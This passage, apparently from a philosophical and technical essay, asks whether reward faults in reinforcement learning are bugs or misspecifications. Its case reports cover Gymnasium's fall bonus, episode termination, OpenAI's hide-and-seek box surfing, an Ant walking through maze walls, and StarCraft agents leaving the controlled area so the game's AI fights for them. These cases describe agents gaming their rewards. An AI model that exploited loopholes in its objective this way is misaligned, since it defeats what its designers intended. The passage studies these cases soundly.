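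This case is harder than quus because both readings of "forward" are sensible, so common sense can't rule out either one, whereas no one would choose a function as silly as quus. It is easier in another way, because the robot was meant to walk across a room and it left the room instead. Everyone can agree that the behaviour is an exploit and that the program needs changing, but there may be no answer to whether the fault was a bug or a misspecification.

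### Replies to Kripke

The most common reply is that the person meant plus because they were disposed to say 125 if asked. Appealing to what a designer would have said about a case had they foreseen it is a version of this reply. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that a disposition only describes what someone will do, while a meaning determines what they ought to do. Paul Boghossian turned this into a test in 1989, in a passage that Turner also quotes: we should be able to read off the correct use of a word from whatever gives the word its meaning. Anna's dispositions fail this test because she was disposed both to say "cell 5" when asked and, at least that afternoon, to type `<=`. We can dismiss the typing as a slip only if we already know that the spoken answer expresses what she meant.

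Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke answers that simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses about a fact, but can't supply the fact if there isn't one. Preferring the simpler rule is still sound practical advice, and it would rightly rule out most absurd readings of a reward program. It doesn't help much with "forward", since neither reading is obviously simpler.

Some philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state, which we shouldn't expect to explain in other terms. Kripke finds such a state mysterious. Even those who accept this view for addition, which people learn thoroughly and use all their lives, may doubt that a designer had any such state about a robot turning around.

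In the answer he develops on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. People accept that someone means plus when that person's answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct the person when the answers don't. On this view, such agreement makes some uses of a word correct and others incorrect, so a colleague who says in a code review that "forward" obviously means towards the far wall is not only guessing at the designer's state of mind.

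Turner also appeals to something outside the individual. He argues that the agreed rules of addition fix the meaning of "plus", and that a person decides to let those rules govern a machine. This suits programming languages, his main subject, because they have published rules. It also suits a reward designer who can point to a public definition, such as straight-line distance in metres. It helps less when the designer has a half-formed idea and no public definition for it, and a determined sceptic can still ask which rules the person decided on.

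### Whether software can malfunction

Kripke's adding machine could break down. Whether a program can break down is disputed, and the answer affects what "reward bug" can mean.

Floridi and colleagues say that an individual artefact *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car, but it fails more often than other motors of the same model. Copies of a program don't differ from one another in this way. Every copy of a factorial program that adds instead of multiplying gives the same wrong answers, so the fault must lie in the design rather than in any one copy. Floridi and colleagues also trace the failure of a patch for the online game EVE Online to its design. The patch included a file called boot.ini, the name of a file that Windows needed to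 start, and thousands of computers would not start up after installing it. Every copy of the patch would have done this.

They do allow that a type of software can *misfunction*, in a loose sense, if it has a harmful side effect that a comparable type avoids. Their example is a word processor that restarts whenever the user switches from a left-to-right language to a right-to-left one and indents the text, while a rival product does not. A referee asked what would happen in a world with only one word processor. They answer that one can describe the functional requirements abstractly enough for a sound version to be possible in principle, and compare the actual product with that version. The comparison depends on what somebody requires of a word processor.

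On this view, reward bugs and misspecifications are both faults in how people made the program, rather than breakdowns. But Floridi and colleagues ask separately whether an algorithm satisfies its specification and whether the specification fulfils the intention behind it. A reward program has a bug if it fails the first check, and is misspecified if its specification fails the second.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument makes two assumptions. One is that software is a self-contained unit, and the other is that engineers use it to exert complete control over what a machine does. They argue that neither holds in current practice. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other people's activities affect how it is built and run. Performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without any hardware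 failure or design error. What failed, why it failed and who could have foreseen it are questions that, as de Haas and Houkes put it in a short summary, generally have no single clear answer.

Reward programs can easily fail in this way. Suppose the walking reward gets the torso's speed from a library that other people maintain, and a new release reports it in centimetres per second instead of metres per second. The reward for speed is now a hundred times larger, which makes the penalty for wasting energy negligible by comparison. Nobody has changed the reward file, its design was sound when its author finished it, and the library's maintainers announced the change. The program has a bug because it no longer computes the intended rule, but it is hard to say who made a mistake.

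Defenders of the design view can reply that a careful designer would have fixed the library's version. Buda and colleagues make a similar objection. They accept that the two assumptions no longer hold, but point out that de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the Windows engineers for not refusing the game's request to delete a file, which moves the responsibility from one group of software engineers to another.

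Both sides still need a standard outside the code. Floridi and colleagues need it to call addition an error, and de Haas and Houkes need it to call a change in performance undesirable. But if de Haas and Houkes are right that many people influence what a program does, it is less obvious that the standard should be one designer's intent.

### Rivals to the designer's intent

The most radical alternative is to do without purposes. Rapaport argues that the basic form of a program is "do A", without "in order to accomplish G". A program meant to compute one function may compute another and still be a perfectly good expression of an algorithm. A program that does arbitrary arithmetic for no reason is still a program. This seems right as an account of what makes something a program, but a program without a purpose can't be wrong. If a researcher generates a thousand random reward functions to test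 a learning algorithm, without wanting any particular behaviour, there is no intended behaviour for an agent to depart from.

Written documents and tests are a more serious alternative to intent as the standard for whether a program is wrong. In the OpenAI case, the published equation matched the team's intent, so we have to imagine cases where the two differ. If the equation had contained a misprint and the code had the sign the team wanted, the team would have corrected the paper and left the code alone, because in this case intent overrides the document.

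The designer's intent doesn't always determine whether a program is wrong. Suppose a researcher publishes the corridor as a benchmark, with `distance <= 1` in both the description and the code, and announces that she meant `<` only after two hundred groups have reported results on it. Many of the groups would say that the program is correct and that she is proposing a different benchmark. Lampson uses the term *de facto specs* for properties that clients come to depend on even though no specification includes them. For instance, a popular Windows 3 application had a bug that made one of its routines alter some unused memory, with no visible effect. The same bug crashed the application under Windows 95, and the fix was a special check in Windows for that one application.

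Turner explains how a document can acquire this authority. A description of what clients want starts as a theory, which the developers revise whenever a client tells them it is wrong. Once it is stable, they begin to judge the software by it, and it has "hardened into a rule", a phrase Turner borrows from Wittgenstein. The process can also reverse. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas note that when a program doesn't match its specification, the team sometimes revises the specification because it was unrealistic or mistaken, and that a team may accept a program that matches only well enough for its main use.

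Community convention might also determine whether a program is wrong. Duncan's definition of an artefact, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, requires a community that recognises the thing as serving its purpose. But convention is often only evidence of intent. A reviewer who sees a program return a positive number for every collision will probably call it a bug, and will withdraw the remark on learning that the training code *minimises* this number. Convention matters more when one person asks another to write the program. Suppose a team leader asks a contractor to reward movement to the left but means what everyone else calls the right, and the contractor's code rewards movement to the left. If a bug is a mismatch with what the designer meant, and the leader is the designer, the code has a bug. But most people would say that the code is fine and the leader misspoke.

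In Buda and Primiero's 2024 account of correctness, a program's specification combines the demands of everyone involved, including designers, programmers, owners, policy makers and end users. Privacy law, for example, can make a program unacceptable whatever its designer wanted. Buda and colleagues illustrate the approach with Tatsuo Horiuchi, who took up painting in retirement using the line and fill tools in Excel. Nobody had designed Excel for this, but its developers later improved the drawing tools and promoted his technique. So Buda and colleagues don't count an unforeseen use as an error. A *pragmatic miscomputation* occurs only when a system allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids.

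That definition is reasonable for retired painters but too lenient for an optimizer. No specification forbade the robot to leave through the door, so nothing had gone wrong until somebody added a prohibition. The optimizer would then search for high reward among the actions still permitted. Users' purposes do help identify misspecifications. A hospital whose robots stop one cell short of their chargers has a legitimate complaint against Ben, even though his program does exactly what he intended.

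In these cases, intent can both supply the content of a rule and give the rule authority over a program. A document, a convention or a user's needs can supply the content instead, but a text has no authority until people treat it as binding, and those people need not be the program's designers. Turner adopts the maker's perspective, yet one of his examples is a log that he finds in a field and decides to use as a doorstop. From then on he can judge whether it is a good doorstop. Clara could likewise find Anna's program on an old server and adopt it unchanged, and it would be correct for her. The claim that the standard is the designer's intent is therefore too strong. A program can be wrong only by a standard that some person or group has adopted for it, and the designer is the usual source because the designer is usually the first to adopt one.

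### What a separate specification changes

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each write down their rule before anyone writes the code, and all three end up with the `<=` program.

| Designer | Written rule | Does the program match the rule? | Does the rule serve the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Pay 1 in cell 5 only | No, it also pays in cell 4 | Yes |
| Ben | Pay 1 in cells 4 and 5 | Yes | No, the cable is too short |
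| Clara | Pay 1 in cells 4 and 5 | Yes | Yes |

The robots are still identical, but a colleague can now find Anna's bug by comparing the code with the document, without watching a robot or asking Anna what she intended.

Engineers call this comparison of a system with its specification *verification*. *Validation* is checking whether the system meets the needs of the people it is for. The software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as checking whether you are building the product right, and validation as checking whether you are building the right product.

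Verifying the corridor program takes six comparisons, one for each cell, and the person making them needn't know anything about chargers. For a robot whose joints can take countless angles, nobody can check every case, so testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none. A partial specification is still useful. Lampson calls a statement about one aspect of behaviour a *property*, and one property would have been enough to catch OpenAI's flipped sign: of two continuations with the same penalty, the one the reward model scores higher must get the higher reward.

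Validation has to go beyond the documents. Ben's program matches his written rule, so he will discover his mistake only by measuring the cable or trying to plug in a robot from cell 4. Lampson writes that you can't prove a specification is what you want, since "what standard would you judge it against?" He advises keeping the specification simple, and he thinks one of 20 pages won't be correct.

The distinction between verification and validation doesn't quite match the one between bugs and misspecifications. If Anna makes her slip in the document and then codes faithfully from it, the program will pass verification. It still has a bug, because it departs from what she meant, but she will find it only through validation, when she asks whether the written rule is the one she wanted.

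Verification also cannot show that a program is right unless the specification is independent of the code. If a colleague or a language model describes the reward by reading the finished program, that description is a theory in Turner's sense. A match with the program shows that the description is accurate, but the program may still be wrong. The same is true of tests made by recording the rewards the program currently returns.

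Writing a rule down doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because "forward" is as ambiguous in writing as it was in the team's heads. But it lets other people read the rule before training begins. If a reviewer asks "forward relative to what?", the team has to choose, and there is then an intended rule for a robot that turns round, where before there may have been none. Often nobody asks until an agent has found the case. Lampson remarks that in practice specifications and code evolve together, because people can't tell what a specification should be until they see its effects. A team that has watched its robot walk out of the door will add a line about the far wall to the specification, and may well call the original program buggy, even though the rule it broke was written after the program.

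## Case reports: when an episode ends and what the last step pays

A reward program has to return a number for the last step of an episode, even if nobody has decided what it should be. This makes *off-by-one errors* (mistakes about whether to count the first or last item in a series) easy to make. Documentation, variable names and later fixes show what the designers intended in some of the cases below, but in others they may not have intended anything in particular.

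### A bonus paid on the fall

The Ant is a simulated four-legged robot in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. It runs in a physics engine called MuJoCo. The Ant earns reward for moving forward and loses some for violent movements. It also earns a bonus of 1 for each step on which it is "healthy", mainly meaning that its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres off the ground. By default, the episode ends when the Ant becomes unhealthy or after 1,000 steps.

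Before version 5, which came out in 2024, the program paid this bonus on every step, including the one on which the robot fell. Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the current documentation, records the change as a "Fixed bug", as do the companion pages *Hopper*, *Inverted Pendulum* and *Inverted Double Pendulum*. At least these four robots had the fault, and for the double pendulum the stray bonus was 10 instead of 1. Walker2d, a two-legged robot, has a similar bonus and the same option to end an episode when it is unhealthy, as the Farama Foundation documents, so it was open to the same mistake. HalfCheetah was not, because its episodes all have the same length. (Some older versions of the Ant also reported every contact force as zero, but that is a fault in the simulator.)

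The older documentation is good but imperfect evidence of intent. Gym's *Ant*, written for Gymnasium's predecessor, lists a reward of 1 for every timestep that the ant is alive. This leaves unclear whether the ant gets the reward on the step in which it falls, since it is alive when the step begins and "dead" when it ends. Another page from before the fix, also from the Farama Foundation, is more exact. It says the robot gets the bonus if it is healthy "after timestep", which rules out a bonus for the step in which it falls. But that page describes the two-legged walker and calls it "the ant". Somebody seems to have copied the sentence from one robot's page to another's, so it may not reflect much thought about the last step.

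The blog post *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) reproduces old code for one of the robots. One function ends the episode if the robot is unhealthy, and another adds `healthy_reward` to the total. The program could already detect a fallen robot, but it added the bonus anyway. The programmer may have forgotten the check, or may have thought it unnecessary because an unhealthy robot never takes another step, overlooking the step on which it becomes unhealthy. Either way, the programmer meant to reward only healthy robots and the program also rewarded fallen ones, so the fault is a bug.

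### The value of a lunge

Suppose a robot has one step left before the time limit. If it stays upright, it earns 0.5 for progress and a bonus of 1, for a total of 1.5. If it lunges forward and falls, it earns 1.2 for progress. Lunging is the better choice if the program also gives the bonus on a fall, which raises the total to 2.2, but the worse choice if the program withholds it.

Earlier in the episode the fault hardly matters, because falling also forfeits every later bonus. With $n$ steps left, a robot that lunges immediately gets 2.2 under the faulty program, while one that stays upright and lunges on the last step gets

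$$1.5(n-1) + 2.2$$

With two steps left, waiting already earns more, 3.7 compared with 2.2. At the start of a 1,000-step episode, it earns almost 1,500 more. The fault raises the best possible total from 1,500 to 1,500.7, an increase of less than 0.05%. Even that gain requires the robot to detect its last step, and the Ant's observations consist of positions, velocities and contact forces, with no step count.

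Yet the Farama Foundation reported faster learning after the fix, probably because untrained robots fall early and often. (The figure of 5–7% faster training in the same announcement is for a different change, which removed observations that were always zero.) A robot that falls on its tenth step collects ten bonuses from the faulty program and nine from the corrected one. The corrected program withholds the bonus as soon as the robot falls, whereas under the faulty one the robot learns that falling is bad only by learning to predict the bonuses it would have earned later. So a fault can slow down the search for the best policy even if it has almost no effect on what that policy is.

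The Farama Foundation gave the corrected robots a new version number and kept older versions available. That was sensible, since researchers had used these robots in hundreds of papers or more, and anyone comparing results with those papers may need the version that rewards the fall.

### Ending an episode as a hidden reward

Falling is expensive for these robots only because no reward follows the end of an episode. Many algorithms build this in explicitly. They learn a *value* $V(s)$ for each state $s$, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. After a step that pays $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they adjust the old state's value towards a target:

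$$y = \begin{cases} r + \gamma V(s') & \text{if the episode continues} \\ r & \text{if it ends} \end{cases}$$

The second line sets the value of everything after the episode ends to zero. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, points out that zero is neutral only if rewards average zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if an agent expects a reward of 1 on every future step, continuing is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, which it loses if the episode ends. If it expects −1 on every step, continuing is worth −100, so it does better by ending the episode.

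Adding 2 to every reward would turn the second agent into the first. If every episode had the same length, this would raise all totals equally and leave the best behaviour unchanged. But when the agent can end the episode by falling over, adding a constant can reverse which behaviour is best. Kobayashi tested this on the double pendulum by adding constants that made the reward always positive or always negative. When the value after an ending was set to zero, as is usual, one algorithm reached an average score of 8,662 with positive rewards and 35.5 with negative ones. With Kobayashi's alternative, which deliberately underestimates the value of an ending, it reached 9,358 and 8,132.

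A designer who subtracts 1 from a robot's reward at each step to make it hurry may have written exactly the rule they intended. They probably never decided that the robot should be able to avoid further penalties by falling over and ending the episode. If the robot learns to fall, the fault is a misspecification, because the rule was a poor choice for episodes that can end early.

In imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, no designer chooses the sign of the reward. In 2018 Kostrikov and colleagues showed that many implementations wrongly gave terminal states a value of zero, which biased agents towards ending episodes or prolonging them, depending on the sign of the learned reward. In *DERAIL* (2020), Freire, Gleave and colleagues turned Kostrikov's example into two small tests. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states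 until time runs out, or step into a third state and end the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that trains an agent to imitate an expert so closely that a second network can't tell them apart. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. A researcher who tested only the first two on a walking robot, which does well by staying upright, could easily have mistaken their bias for skill.

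The termination condition can contain most of the task. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far. The reward code gives a reward of 1 and doesn't mention the pole. According to the documentation of the imitation software library, an algorithm can solve CartPole by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. If the reward is positive, the agent should make the episode last, and it can only do that by keeping the pole up. For this reason, the library by default blocks training for several algorithms in environments where episodes vary in length.

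A survival bonus can also go wrong by turning into a penalty. *PhySA* (2026) moved a walking reward from Gymnasium's simulated Humanoid to the Unitree G1, a shorter robot. The reward included a bonus for staying above 1.1 metres, but the G1 is only 0.793 metres high when it stands, so it never earned the bonus and instead received a penalty of 10 on every step, however well it stood. If all episodes had the same length, this constant penalty would only remove the incentive to stand, but if falling ended the episode, the robot could reduce its total penalty by falling quickly.

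The team set the threshold to 0.769 times the robot's standing height, or 0.610 metres for the G1, and the bonus went from never firing to firing 94.1% of the time. Their main result, a comparison of how smoothly the robot walked, still wasn't statistically significant. They call the fault a bug, and the evidence supports them. Nobody intended an "alive bonus" that a standing robot can't earn, and the Farama Foundation tells users in its announcement to adjust the healthy height for each robot. But the same line with the same number was correct for the Humanoid, and became wrong when the team changed the robot.

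### Running out of time

An episode can also end because it has reached a time limit. Gymnasium calls this *truncation*, and it calls an ending such as a robot's fall *termination*. A robot that has fallen will receive no more reward, but one that is still walking well at step 1,000 would have continued to receive it. A learning algorithm that treats truncation as termination assigns the walking robot's future a value of zero. If the reward would have continued at 1.5 per step, the correct value with $\gamma = 0.99$ is 150.

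The usual remedy is to use the first line of the target, for an episode that continues, when time runs out. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a driving simulator whose time limit depends on route length, with 2,000 steps for 500 metres. The software marks the state at the limit as non-terminal, so that learning can account for rewards beyond it. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, treat a fall in their analysis as a state that the robot never leaves, but only truncate their experiments at 1,000 steps. Separating truncation from termination also removes the incentive to lunge on the last step. When the learner counts rewards beyond the limit, staying upright is worth $1.5 + 0.99 \times 150 = 150$, against 2.2 for the lunge.

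Whether zero is a mistake depends on what the limit is for. Zero is right if the robot's battery lasts exactly 1,000 steps, because the robot can earn nothing after that, but wrong if the team chose 1,000 to keep training runs short. The line of code that sets the limit and the rewards the program gives are the same in both cases.

Sometimes the learning algorithm itself contains the off-by-one error. In a forum post titled *PPO bug*, a user of a training library described a small example where state A leads either to B or to an immediate end, B leads to C, and C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. B should be worth $\gamma$, since the reward is one step away. The user found that the library valued it at 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer B to stopping. Another participant confirmed that the user had understood the algorithm correctly. The library's behavior is plainly a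 bug because it departs from the algorithm's published definition, regardless of what any reward designer wanted.

### The humanoid that glided on its hips

In a common walking benchmark, a humanoid's episode ends when its torso drops below a set height. *AI Finds A Way* explains this rule in terms of efficiency, since it saves the computing time that the robot would otherwise spend on the floor. The rule also makes it easier to credit good behaviour. If a robot walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed about on the ground, the penalties for wasted energy would count against the earlier good steps.

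In a 2024 paper, Batra and colleagues removed the cut-off to see what would happen. They were searching for as many different gaits as possible, and classified each one by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground. Without the cut-off, the robot achieved a score close to zero for both feet, which had seemed impossible. It fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet.

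The height rule had in effect required walking on the feet, although that was not its purpose. Other teams also justify such rules by their effect on learning. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) ends an episode when the robot's body drops below 60 centimetres, to keep unrecoverable states out of the training data. The paper adds that termination conditions strongly affect what the robot learns.

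Even a rule meant only to detect falls involves choices that people may not notice. For a humanoid on rough ground, *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tried ending the episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, and alternatively when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. Both rules catch a humanoid that crumples, but if the first measures straight-line distance, it would miss one lying at full stretch, which the second would catch.

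The gliding humanoid is not a bug, since Batra and colleagues deleted the cut-off on purpose and the reward function still rewarded what its designers meant it to. Whether it is a misspecification depends on the aim. For someone who wants a walking robot, it is a misspecification to reward forward speed and let the robot carry on after a fall. Batra and colleagues, however, wanted to find unusual gaits, and they found one. In the original benchmark, the reward and cut-off together mostly served the designers' aim, though the designers perhaps didn't know how much this depended on the cut-off. As with the forgotten speed cap in the first section, removing a line that looks dispensable can expose a fault elsewhere.

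### The last tiles in CarRacing

In CarRacing, a car drives round a randomly generated track made of $N$ tiles. It loses 0.1 reward per frame and gains $1000/N$ on its first visit to each tile. A setting called `lap_complete_percent`, 0.95 by default, is meant to count a lap as complete once the car has visited 95% of the tiles. The program checks this when the car first visits the start tile, but the car begins the episode there, so that first visit is already over and the check never triggers. Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* explains that a lap is therefore complete only when the car has visited every tile.

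The two rules can produce noticeably different scores. Suppose a car cuts a corner, misses one tile out of 300, and returns to the start after 732 frames. Under the 95% rule, it would finish with about 923.5 points. Under the actual rule, it has to continue, losing 0.1 points per frame, until it finds the missing tile or reaches the limit of 1,000 frames. If it never finds the tile, it ends with about 896.7 points.

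The setting's name, its default value and the documentation's statement of what it is "intended to dictate" all indicate a bug. The faulty code is in the termination condition, though, and the reward program gives the correct reward for every frame and tile. According to an older version of the *Car Racing* page, the episode finishes when the car has visited all the tiles, and `lap_complete_percent` determines when a lap is complete. A researcher with only that page could have defended either rule as the intended one.

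CarRacing also used to label a completed lap as a truncation. A learner that counts expected future reward after a truncation would have tried to estimate the value of driving on after the finish, when no tiles were left to reward and each frame subtracted 0.1 from the reward. Version 3 labeled it a termination instead. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* describe this as a change to how the environment ends, but describe two changes to another environment in the same list as bug fixes. The milder wording may be right, because Kobayashi remarked in 2023 that benchmark libraries had only recently started to distinguish time limits from other endings, so the original designers may have had no view about which kind of ending a finished lap was.

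### Last steps that nobody decided

CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step, including the one on which the pole tips over. The limit is 500 steps, so an agent whose pole tips on step 500 gets the same score as one whose pole is still standing. The old healthy bonus worked the same way. But CartPole's stated rule includes the terminating step, so the program does what its designers meant. In the release that fixed the robots, the Gymnasium team kept this rule as CartPole's default and added an option to stop giving the reward of 1 on terminating states. The default isn't a bug, though someone who cares whether the pole is standing at the end might call it a slight misspecification.

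In some cases between these two, nobody has chosen a rule for the last step. Padding every episode to the same length can stop agents from gaining anything by ending one early, but the program then has to assign a reward to the added steps. In a GitHub discussion in January 2023, the developer PavelCz suggested an optional setting for this reward, with 0 as the default, or perhaps repeating the previous reward. In EarlyTerm−, padding with 0 still gives agents a reason to end early, while repeating the last −1 makes ending no better than carrying on. PavelCz thought that the padded and unpadded versions should basically count as two different environments.

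The designers of the Ant could have said without thinking whether a robot that has just fallen should get a bonus for being healthy, because the name of the bonus contains the answer. But a designer asked what reward an agent should get after an episode is over may have to decide on the spot. Until the designer decides, there is no intended rule for the padding after the episode, so giving it a reward of 0 can't be a bug, though it may still train an agent that nobody wants.

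## Case reports: simulator physics nobody intended

A reward program computes a reward from measurements of the environment, such as the height of a torso or the force on a foot. In robotics research, these measurements usually come from a simulator that the reward designer rarely wrote. Google DeepMind owns MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the Ant, and the Farama Foundation maintains the Ant's environment, including its standard reward. A researcher who wants the Ant to do something new writes another reward that relies on both.

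The engine's makers and the designer who uses it each have their own specification. If the makers state that a heavy box will sink slightly into the floor, a box that sinks is correct for them. It is a fault for a designer who rewards a robot for getting a box as low as possible and never imagined that the floor would give way. So whether the simulator has a bug can depend on whose specification is used.

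### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The agents were spheres that could move, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place. On each step the hiders earned 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The reward had no terms for boxes or ramps. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and neither team earned anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

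The hiders took about 25 million episodes to learn to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter, which the team called box surfing. The team had thought the ramp locking would be the last stage. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts, but not the surfing.

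Surfing works because the "move" action applies a force to the agent's own body whether or not the agent is touching the ground. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across a room, because every push on the crate pushes the person back. The agents' force had no such reaction, so a seeker that grabbed the box under it and moved forward took the box along.

*AI Finds A Way* describes surfing as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator, but it quotes an explanation from OpenAI that attributes surfing to how the agents move, which the environment's designers had chosen. MuJoCo computed the correct motion for the force it received. Its documentation suggests using one of its components to model jets and propellers, and surfing would be physically correct if each agent had an invisible propeller.

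It is harder to say whether the environment had a bug, because that depends on how its designers thought of the agents. If they thought of them as walking, they didn't intend agents to be able to apply force in mid-air. If they thought of them as pucks that slide under their own power, the code worked as intended and only the consequence surprised them. The agents were spheres with controls for force and turning, which fits either idea, and quite possibly nobody had chosen between them.

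Another exploit needed no odd physics. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the first versions of the playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall, ran away behind it forever, and always won. Packt, a technology publisher, summarised OpenAI's account more mildly, saying that without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders would in rare cases take a box and run endlessly. In both accounts, the cause was the layout of the environment together with a reward that didn't depend on distance. A hider that has run far enough away really is hidden, so the reward program followed its intended rule, but that rule was a poor choice for an endless plain. The team added walls and a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

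The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the wall at a corner of the play area, where the seekers couldn't reach them. This worked only if the ramp was at the right angle. The seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch them into the air. OpenAI attributed the vanishing ramps to MuJoCo's contact physics, so in this case the engine did contribute.

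Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of the six strategies that make up their main result, but their discussion also lists it among the "unwanted behaviours" that future environments should avoid. OpenAI's announcement mentions strategies "we did not know our environment supported", which reads as more proud than regretful. These judgments are compatible because surfing is good evidence that competition keeps producing new strategies but poor evidence that the agents are learning skills a person could use.

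### How solid a wall is

MuJoCo's makers chose to let simulated bodies overlap a little. The *Computation* chapter of the engine's documentation explains why its contacts are *soft* rather than *hard*, meaning that bodies can overlap as well as touch. All real materials deform under pressure, and soft contacts suit the numerical optimisation people use the engine for. They also make it possible to calculate force from motion. If someone pushes against a perfectly rigid wall and nothing moves, the motion contains no information about how hard they are pushing, but if the wall yields slightly, the force can be worked out from its movement. The documentation defines the distance between two bodies as negative when they penetrate each other. A perfectly hard contact is a mathematical limit that is "not allowed in MuJoCo", though users can build models that behave much as if their contacts were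 hard.

The user decides how soft. MuJoCo's *Modeling*, the guide for people who build environments, gives the depth to which a body sinks when it comes to rest:

$$r = a\,(1-d)\,T^2 \zeta^2$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration that the body would have if the contact weren't there. The impedance $d$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the contact, $T$ is the time the contact takes to correct an overlap, and $\zeta$ controls how much it bounces. For a box lying on a floor, $a$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. With $d = 0.9$, $T = 0.02$ seconds and $\zeta = 1$, which are close to the default settings, the box sinks by

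$$9.81 \times 0.1 \times 0.0004 \approx 0.0004 \text{ metres}$$

or 0.4 millimetres. A force ten times its weight would press it in by 4 millimetres. Reducing $T$ to 0.004 seconds makes the overlap 25 times smaller, but the guide advises keeping $T$ at least twice as long as the simulator's time step, so harder walls need shorter steps and slower simulations.

Some overlap between a ramp and a wall is therefore correct by the engine's specification. The formula doesn't cover a ramp that passes right through, since it describes a body at rest in a wall that is holding it. Neither the engine nor the environment's design is solely to blame. The contact model made the trick possible, but the environment's designers chose the wall thickness, contact settings and time step, and different choices might have stopped it.

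An independent researcher met the same problem while using MuJoCo to test how well language models design mechanical parts. In the discussion thread *body with mesh geom fits through hole slightly smaller than it*, the researcher describes a ball that fell through the hole in a funnel despite being 1% too wide, and asks whether the cause was a mistake in the set-up or a trade-off built into the engine. The first person to reply blamed gravity, which was ten times its usual value. The researcher had chosen that value because of the model's units, and the ball still fell through after everything was rescaled. A harder contact, with $T$ at 0.004 seconds for a time step of 0.002, and an extra pass that suppresses slipping seemed to work.

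The researcher was testing part designs and needed a ball that didn't fit to stay out, so the engine's default softness, which lets objects sink slightly into each other, was a fault. Someone using the same engine to teach a robot to walk can ignore a foot that sinks 0.4 millimetres into the floor. Whether the softness is a fault depends on what the simulation is meant for.

### The ant in the maze

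In AntMaze, the Ant has to find its way through a maze to a goal. In 2025 the user abagaria, in *[Bug Report] Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze* reported that the Ant could walk through the walls. To encourage exploration, the user had added a novelty reward for reaching states the Ant had seldom visited. The Ant rarely went through walls at first, but did so more and more reliably as training continued. A plot of its positions shows one path entering a wall near the start and coming out near the goal.

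This is a single user's report, and "collision detection failure" is that user's diagnosis. Soft contacts or the way the maze's walls were built may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the novelty reward worked as intended, because the inside of a wall is a highly unfamiliar place in a maze. The fault was in the environment, if we expect a maze's walls to be solid.

The case also shows that training can make a rare fault common, because the agent repeats whatever earns reward. An engineer who tested the maze with random movements might have seen the ant slip through very rarely and thought it too unlikely to matter.

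### Somebody else fights the battle

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a set of training tasks based on the strategy game StarCraft II. In the full game, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies. The challenge keeps only the fighting. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in scripted AI controls the other side.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls the early experiments. The rewards were rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. Then they looked at the behaviour and saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's own AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent" and which already controlled the enemy, then took back control of the agents' units and fought the battle for them.

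The fault was in the layer between StarCraft and the learning algorithm, which let the game's built-in AI take control of units when the researchers didn't want it to. The game itself worked properly, since a commercial game needs a good way to run units that no player is controlling. The reward program also worked as its designers intended, because it rewarded success in battle and the battles went well. The agents' other well-known exploit, which involved regenerating shields, did come from the reward. Samvelyan and colleagues changed the layer so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

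That boundary contained a bug if the team meant every unit to stay under the agents' control until the battle ended, but not if they simply hadn't considered what would happen at the edge. Foerster's account supports only the weaker conclusion that the result was useless for training agents to control StarCraft units, though it would have satisfied a player who wanted to win and didn't care how.

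### The contact forces that vanished and returned

The Ant's reward includes a small penalty for hitting things hard. The environment records the external force and torque on each part of the body, limits each number to between −1 and 1, and multiplies the sum of their squares by 0.0005. The current version has 78 such numbers, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.039 per step, compared with a bonus of 1 for being healthy.

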